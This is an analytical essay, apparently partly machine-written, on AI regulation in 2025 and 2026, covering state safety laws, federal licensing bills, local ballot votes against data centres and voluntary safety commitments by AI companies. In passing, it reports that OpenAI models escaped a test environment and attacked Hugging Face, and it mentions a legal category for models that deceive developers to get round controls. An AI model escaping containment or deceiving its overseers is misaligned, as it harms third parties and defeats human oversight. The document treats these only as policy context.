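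New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original text was closer to SB 1047. It set a $100 million threshold for compute costs and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

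| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Catastrophe | "Mass casualties" or $500 million, with some variation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
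| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The reporting deadlines are easy to check once everyone agrees that a reportable incident has happened. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face are not known to have injured anyone, so their escape would count only under the fourth. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially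 higher risk of catastrophe. A company has 15 days to report such an incident, but the company itself first decides whether there is anything to report.

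## Does a licence turn a vague standard into something that can be checked?

SB 1047 would have left each developer to judge whether it was taking reasonable care. Under a licensing system, a public body makes that judgement in advance. The developer submits its evidence and may go ahead only if officials approve.

If the agency publishes a list of the licences it has issued, anyone can then check whether a company has permission. Somebody still has to decide whether the model is safe, but that is now the agency's job. Outsiders can judge how well the agency does it only if they can see its standard and the evidence.

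### Drugs and reactors

American law already works this way for medicines. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new drug, and it has to support its application with well-controlled trials. Few patients could assess those trials, but a pharmacist can easily look up whether the agency approved the drug. The agency also publishes much of its scientific review of the drugs it approves, so outside doctors can dispute its reasoning.

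Nuclear regulators step in earlier, since a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a power plant as well as to run it. The legal standard, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, is about as vague as "reasonable care", but the commission has made it more specific with engineering rules and numerical guidelines. One guideline is that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that chance by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

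Both agencies had decades to develop their methods. An AI agency would have to start with capability tests, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

### Who would decide, and on what test

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

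Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman testify in 2023. That September they published a short framework for a licensing law, and in 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938. In 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed a federal charter for AI developers. The same year, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

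| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | A new federal agency | Safety standards still to be written | No development above the threshold |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | An independent oversight body | Whether the developer has adequate programmes for managing risk, testing models and reporting incidents | No licence for advanced general-purpose models or high-risk uses |
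| S. 2938, 2025 | The Energy Department runs tests but approves nothing | Whether the developer takes part and hands over what officials request | No release if the developer does not take part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Sanders-Casar charter, 2026 | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules still to be written | No building or selling of advanced AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Private auditors licensed by the government | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Release can go ahead |

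S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, resembles an approval law but sets no pass mark. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and the model itself. The department would then give the developer a report on the model's risks. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on every test.

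Outsiders could therefore check compliance easily but learn little about safety from it. The bill has a reasonable plan for addressing this, which is to require the department to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements, based on its test results. Congress would then have some data before it chose a standard. LegisLetter recorded no action on the bill after its referral to committee in September 2025.

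The Sanders-Casar charter is much stricter. After the bill's initial pause, any company that built or sold a system trained with at least 10^25 operations would need a charter. Roll Call reports that the company would also need the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company would have to give the department's secretary complete access to its data centres and digital systems. The secretary could also change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology developed.

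Because the department would write the rules, one administration could charter every applicant and the next could refuse them all, without any change in the law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that AI legislation would still have to survive a presidential veto.

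### Licensing the auditors

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed by Obernolte and Trahan, would license the auditors who check AI developers. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each company would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

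To get a licence, an auditor would propose its own tests and methods, and the centre would decide whether they were adequate. Every six months the auditor would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. If it found faults, it would recommend corrections and give a signed opinion on the company's response.

A company could release a model without waiting for any of this, as long as it published a report on the model's risks by the release date. The Justice Department could seek up to $1 million a day from a company that refused to hire an auditor, denied the auditor access or ignored its own framework. The draft sets no fine for a framework that the auditor considers inadequate, although the centre could write regulations that made some corrections compulsory.

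Under the draft, a company's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might help someone cause a disaster that kills a million people. If the auditor values each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the model passes if the chance of it is below 1 in 100. An auditor who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would approve the precautions, while one who put it at 1 in 50 would not. Nobody has failure rates for AI models like those for pumps and valves, so two competent auditors could easily disagree by that much.

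Companies would choose their own auditors, so they could look for lenient ones. The centre would have to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence from the industry or had verified models that turned out not to be acceptably safe. But auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The public could not easily judge the auditors, because their reports to the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

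*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers doubt the draft will pass the House. Some in industry and Congress oppose the draft.

### Approval without a published standard

In the summer of 2026 the United States came close to licensing AI models without passing any of these bills. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order, as published in the Federal Register, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

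Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces these events and concludes that the scheme was voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

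The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The public could see that OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 12 days before releasing it, but not what test the model had passed or whether anything about it had changed in the meantime.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials could demand concessions for approval, including over the content of a model's output. Neither group offers evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6, but without a published standard the government could not easily prove otherwise. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring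 the government to disclose any restriction on a model and letting companies challenge it in court.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more optimistic. It argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but has the government build the benchmark such an agency would need to tell when a model has become dangerous. This is a fair answer to the objection that no settled safety test exists, since drug regulators also had to develop their methods over time.

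An AI agency could not be as open as a drug regulator. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help somebody build one, and developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. S. 2938 would keep its testing classified for similar reasons. An agency could still publish the abilities it tests for, the level it considers unacceptable and a summary of each result.

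### Delay and the advantage of size

The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application. An AI model review that long would outlast the seven-month lead that Finke estimates American models have over Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that even the summer's restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models.

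One answer is to give the agency a deadline. Drug companies may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects. An AI agency could work the same way, but it would approve models by default whenever it was short of staff. Senate negotiators have considered a similar arrangement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Letting companies release models unless officials stepped in would cause less delay than a licence, but outsiders could not tell whether officials had judged a model safe or had never looked at it.

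Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than a start-up can. This made some critics suspicious of Altman's early support for a licence. Obernolte and Trahan's $500 million revenue test largely deals with the problem by exempting small firms from the audits. S. 2938 and the charter have only a compute threshold, though few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. A revenue test does not prevent the other kind of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to depend for expertise and staff on the companies it regulates. That risk may be higher in AI than in medicine, where universities and hospitals employ many experts who do not work for drug companies.

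### Danger before release

A rule against releasing unapproved models would not have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had not released them. Such a rule also would not cover AI systems that speed up research inside a company. After that summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

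The proposals differ a good deal on internal use. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally. It would still have to take part in the testing programme once it began training the model, and officials could ask to see the model. Obernolte and Trahan's draft requires companies to manage the risks of internal use and to report any loss of control over a model within 15 days. The reporting rule applies even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the July attack.

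Only the charter would require a company to get permission before building an advanced model, as a nuclear operator must before building a plant. This would cover more of the danger, but a secret training run would be much harder for outsiders to notice than an unapproved release.

### "No release without approval" as a demand

As a campaign demand, "no release without approval" is easy to say and to compare with how governments treat medicines. Outsiders can also see when a company breaks it, because journalists and competitors will notice within hours if the company sells a model that is not on the agency's list. But if the company has let people download the model, they may notice too late, since nobody can recall every copy. Foreign developers could also publish models without asking an American agency.

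Voters would find it harder to judge whether the government is protecting them under a licensing law than under the 1963 test ban. Under the ban, no explosions in the atmosphere meant no new fallout. Whether an approved AI model is safe depends on the licensing standard, which officials can lower without changing the law. A campaign could win a licensing agency that approved every model, and the public record would still show perfect compliance.

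Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking that the agency publish each approval with its criteria, a summary of the test results and the reasons for the decision. Outside experts could then check whether the agency had followed its own rules, but they might still disagree about whether the rules were strict enough.

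## Why have data centres become the AI demand that voters can act on?

An AI company usually needs a town's permission to build the data centre where it will train a model. The local council can refuse to rezone farmland for industry, and in many American towns residents can overrule the council by vote. Voters have no such direct power over a training run or a federal licence.

A local ban also does well on the five questions for any demand. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four places in Ohio (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) voted in November 2026 to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The ban applies to a building with an address. Its limit is a power load, which the electricity company has to know before it can connect the site, so officials never have to find out what the chips are calculating. The ban binds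 anyone who wants to build there, and neighbours can see a breach once construction starts. It lasts until the town repeals it.

### Forty votes out of 41

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports for the election site Ballotpedia that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of them. Redbud Consulting's wider count found 45 measures, with opponents losing only the same one. Thirteen of the 41 measures would have favoured data centres, and voters rejected those, although CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 as restrictions on construction.

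| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected rezonings, a land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
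| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected an extra review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Some of the rules set exact thresholds. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day now needs voter approval. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on any project costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors site.

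Overall, 77 per cent of voters in town votes rejected data-centre development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). That is well above the roughly 60 per cent who backed the nuclear freeze in 1982. But the freeze votes covered whole states, while many of these towns voted because residents were already fighting a project. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the town measures.

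The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the measure would not have affected the data centre that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the measure also covered other businesses and would cost a small city too much.

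The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters rejected a measure that would have added extra procedure for future projects. They did not get to vote on a data centre itself. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, said residents had learned of the data centre project only about three weeks before construction began (Rogelberg, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, 2026). *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters partly blamed their defeat on a campaign against the measure.

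### What a local vote can bind

The freeze referendums of 1980 and 1982 were requests to the federal government, which had no obligation to act. Nine of the 41 data-centre measures were also advisory, but most of the others changed what a local authority could approve. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres. A campaigner quoted by Governing pointed out that future city councils could not overturn the ban, even if developers paid to elect friendlier councillors. The developer whose project prompted the vote had withdrawn in March.

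However, residents can't always get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data-centre ordinance they thought too weak. The council repealed it instead of holding a referendum, and the mayor noted that councillors could re-enact it at their next meeting.

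A successful vote binds only one town or county, so a developer can go where the rules are looser. According to MultiState, Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, even though she agreed a moratorium would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centres elsewhere. Caltech researchers found bills for state bans in at least 18 legislatures, many of them stuck in committee. They also found that Texans and Michiganders support a state ban at similar rates, yet 12 Michigan counties have bans and only one Texas county does.

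### Water, bills and noise

Most opponents talk about what a data centre would do to their area. In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre nearby, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also reports a follow-up survey in which opponents gave their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution. The Washington Times (2026) adds that 20 per cent cited living costs and 14 per cent expressed negative views of AI in general.

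Even fewer than that 14 per cent were worried about a catastrophe, since people can also view AI negatively because they are concerned about jobs or dislike chatbots.

Bills may matter less than politicians assume. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which two-thirds expected a local data centre to raise electricity prices. Worries about the community's quality of life, however, were twice as important in explaining whether people supported one. But Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" campaigners knocked on voters' doors.

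AI looks like a more important influence on opinions of data centres when pollsters mention it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 people about five possible influences on their opinion, including AI development. Close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them. When opponents answered an open question in the same survey, the words they used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". Many opponents therefore seem to be concerned about AI, but few raise it unprompted.

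Two commentators draw opposite conclusions from the polls. Masley argues that the backlash is about data centres and what people believe about them, and that a movement hoping to use it would be wrong to assume a hidden motive such as AI safety. *The American people really hate data centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues in effect that local harm cannot be the main reason, because people dislike data centres more than coal plants, which kill some of their neighbours. The post adds that arguments about costs and benefits barely change people's minds. But people may overestimate the harm from data centres, or distrust whoever is making the argument. Even if the post is right that water is not the real objection, people may be objecting to something other than AI risk.

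### The federal moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect these local complaints to AI safety. On 25 March 2026 they announced a bill for a national moratorium on data-centre construction, which Sanders's office called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with warnings about lost jobs and human extinction and quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

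Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. An inspector could check all of these. A site of any size also counts if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.

The second definition matters because a 20-megawatt site can do a lot of computing. At about one kilowatt per chip, it could run 20,000 Nvidia H100s. In 90 days they could perform about 6 × 10^25 training operations, six times the level at which Sanders's later superintelligence bill would pause work on a model. A rule based on megawatts alone would let a company build that site. It would also stop some projects that have little to do with AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting.

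The bill's moratorium would stop the building and upgrading of data centres, including work already under way, but the bill does not define "upgrade". If replacing old chips with faster ones counts, the moratorium would come close to freezing the country's computing power, but nobody could see a breach from the street. If it doesn't count, existing centres could keep getting more powerful. Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze dealt with this problem by allowing only like-for-like replacement.

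The energy secretary could inspect sites and demand documents. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The reports would not have to include how many chips a centre held or what models were trained there, so they would be more useful to neighbours than to anyone monitoring dangerous AI.

To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Since even the United States does not yet have such laws, the ban would probably cover most of the world at first, including allies. Companies could still build abroad with chips from foreign suppliers.

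The conditions for lifting the moratorium are much broader than its definition of a data centre. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the government approves AI products as safe before release
- AI's economic gains benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centres do not raise bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- affected communities can approve or reject them
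- the centres create union jobs

People could argue for years about whether a law "ensures" some of these things, but anyone could check whether the moratorium was still in force, because it would end only when a law expressly ended it. A later Congress could also repeal it without meeting any of the conditions.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and it had nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When the sponsors announced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS News published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

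### How well buildings stand in for AI risk

Even a perfectly enforced ban on construction would leave existing data centres running. A company could train its next model in them, perhaps by taking chips from customers, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. Sanders's office therefore exaggerated when it called the bill a pause to AI development, although a long moratorium would limit how far American companies could expand.

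Companies can also satisfy many opponents without making AI safer. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that President Trump got technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to cover their own electricity costs, and that Oregon passed a law making sites of 20 megawatts or more pay their share. Two days after the November votes, OpenAI promised to listen to communities (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*). It has also started calling its data centres "compute campuses" and offering local benefits (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*).

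Cash might work better than a new name. In the University of Virginia survey, people who did not support a local data centre gave a median of $10,000 as the one-off tax rebate that would change their minds. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that opponents blocked or developers cancelled at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. The rebate would add about a seventh to the cost of an average project. People may not do what they tell a pollster, and 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million, but a developer would need to win over only a majority.

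The protests against nuclear tests had a similar weakness, since they faded along with the fallout.

### Slower building and new allies

Supporters of AI limits can reply that blocking data centres slows the growth of computing power, whatever the voters' reasons. Caltech cites a Heatmap News count of 25 cancelled projects in 2025, up from six in 2024. The Week's figure for early 2026 is three times the 2025 total, though the two counts may use different definitions. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that developers had more than 1,000 proposals pending. Some of the blocked projects will also have moved elsewhere. The figures show that opponents can stop individual projects, but not that the country has less computing power as a result.

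Even a delay could be useful, because in Gan's model of a pause, slower construction would leave inspectors more time to catch a secret programme. But that benefit depends on the rival country slowing down too, which an Ohio zoning vote cannot achieve.

The other reply is that these fights create a constituency for regulating AI. Candidates who criticised data centres did well in November. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) points to Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas after calling for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions, and James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there after promising to end a tax break for data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making the issue central to his campaign. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Ed Markey promised technology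 executives after the election that they would get so many subpoenas they would have to "plant new forests". These results give politicians a reason to take on AI companies, but Democrats did well across the country, so it is hard to know how many votes the issue won.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent between March and the early summer of 2026. The share of people who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent, though it should have risen if anger about data centres were turning into support for AI regulation. Four months is a short time, and 68 per cent was already high, so a constituency for regulation may still be forming. Masley, who doubts that AI safety drives the backlash, thinks politicians might yet persuade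 people that the backlash was "always about" something else.

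## Can developers be held to promises that are loosely worded?

Local votes can keep a data centre out of a town, but they do not affect how companies test models trained elsewhere. To influence testing, governments have often relied on voluntary commitments, public promises by developers that no law enforces. The main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, and critics can embarrass a company only if they can show that it broke its promise.

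### Three sets of promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of commitments. The AI policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

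President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the third set, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, listed nine countries and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

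| Promise | Operative words | Does it name an act? | Does it name a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: safety reports | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | Yes | No |
| White House: risks to society | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | No | No |
| Seoul: safety framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Yes | Yes, the next summit, in February 2025 |
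| Seoul: outsiders' role | "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks | Yes | No |
| Seoul: stopping | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | No |
| Paris: outside testing | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, support the evaluation of models" | Only where appropriate | No |
| Paris: shutdown | "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" | Yes | No |

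Only one of the seven has a deadline. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul text. In a single sentence, the Paris signatories promised to support outside testing "where appropriate" and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to invite no outside testers could argue that it was already complying.

The shutdown promise is easier to check because a government could ask a company to demonstrate its off switch, although the declaration does not specify how fast the switch should work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration has no means of enforcement. The lists of urgent priorities in the Dutch government's copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and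 security* (2026) include "verification" but give no procedure for it. Canada's copy leaves the word out of the same list.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using excerpts from the original text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each question, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Where the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

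The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The table lists some of the highest- and lowest-scoring items.

| Promise | Companies that scored, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
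| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The two researchers disagreed on 117 of their 480 initial scores, nearly a quarter. Wang and colleagues cite ambiguous wording as a core reason. To decide whether a company "empowered" its trust and safety team, for example, they had to invent a test, which required the company to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed this test and OpenAI failed, but a different reasonable test might have reversed those results.

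The team also had to decide what to do when a company's actions pointed in opposite directions. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so a stricter scorer would have found lower compliance from the same evidence.

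Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent.

Low scores can also mislead, because a zero meant that the team found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. This matters most for the lowest-scoring commitment, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on it, but some of them may have had good security and kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and its scores for individual companies fit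 the lower figure.

Specific promises did not reliably score better than vague ones. A promise to run a programme to detect insider threats is fairly specific, but only Anthropic showed that it had one. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. A specific promise mainly makes it easier for people to agree on whether a company has kept it.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

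### When was Google's safety report due?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the White House and made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the AI summit in Seoul. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had already run safety tests. She called the release "experimental" and said a report would come with the full launch. Days earlier, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

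The first report appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. A fuller version, published on 28 April, mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June. "Our ask is simple," PauseAI (2025) wrote, "just that Google honour the promises they’ve already made." On 29 August it published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians that accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

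| Seoul promise | PauseAI's reading | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks "before deploying" a model | A model that anyone can use has been deployed, whatever its label | The release was experimental, and internal tests came first |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | A late first report that mentioned no outside tests broke the spirit of this | Outside experts did test the model |
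| Explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part | Google broke this outright by not answering reporters' questions | It named testers in August |

The wording on timing favours Google, because neither the White House nor the Seoul promise sets a deadline for a safety report. A report that arrived after 22 days therefore did not clearly break either. But the parliamentarians' reading fits the purpose of the promise better, since a safety report is much less useful once millions of people are using the model. The Seoul text also makes no exception for "experimental" releases. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, separated the two complaints, alleging a breach of the "spirit" of the first promise in the table and an explicit breach of the last.

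That last accusation is stronger, because the words "if at all" let Google answer that no outsider was involved but did not excuse it from answering. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information about their own safety work, but that exception is in a separate paragraph and does not cover this promise. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, Google did not say. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute had received the model only after the public release. Even sharing it that late may not have broken the promise about outside evaluations, because Google could say that earlier access was not "appropriate".

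Nobody had the authority to settle the argument. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, commit to a timeline for safety reports, and name each outside tester and the dates of its tests. These commitments would have made the next such argument easier to settle.

Other companies interpreted the promises in their own ways. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". By late August, xAI had released no report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". His campaign is a partial counterexample, since Google disclosed who had tested Gemini only after the parliamentarians complained. But the disclosure took five months, and by then it was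 of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

### Promises to pause

The most important promises were to stop under certain conditions. A September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted three of them. Meta had said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and adequate safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safety measures. Sanders's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

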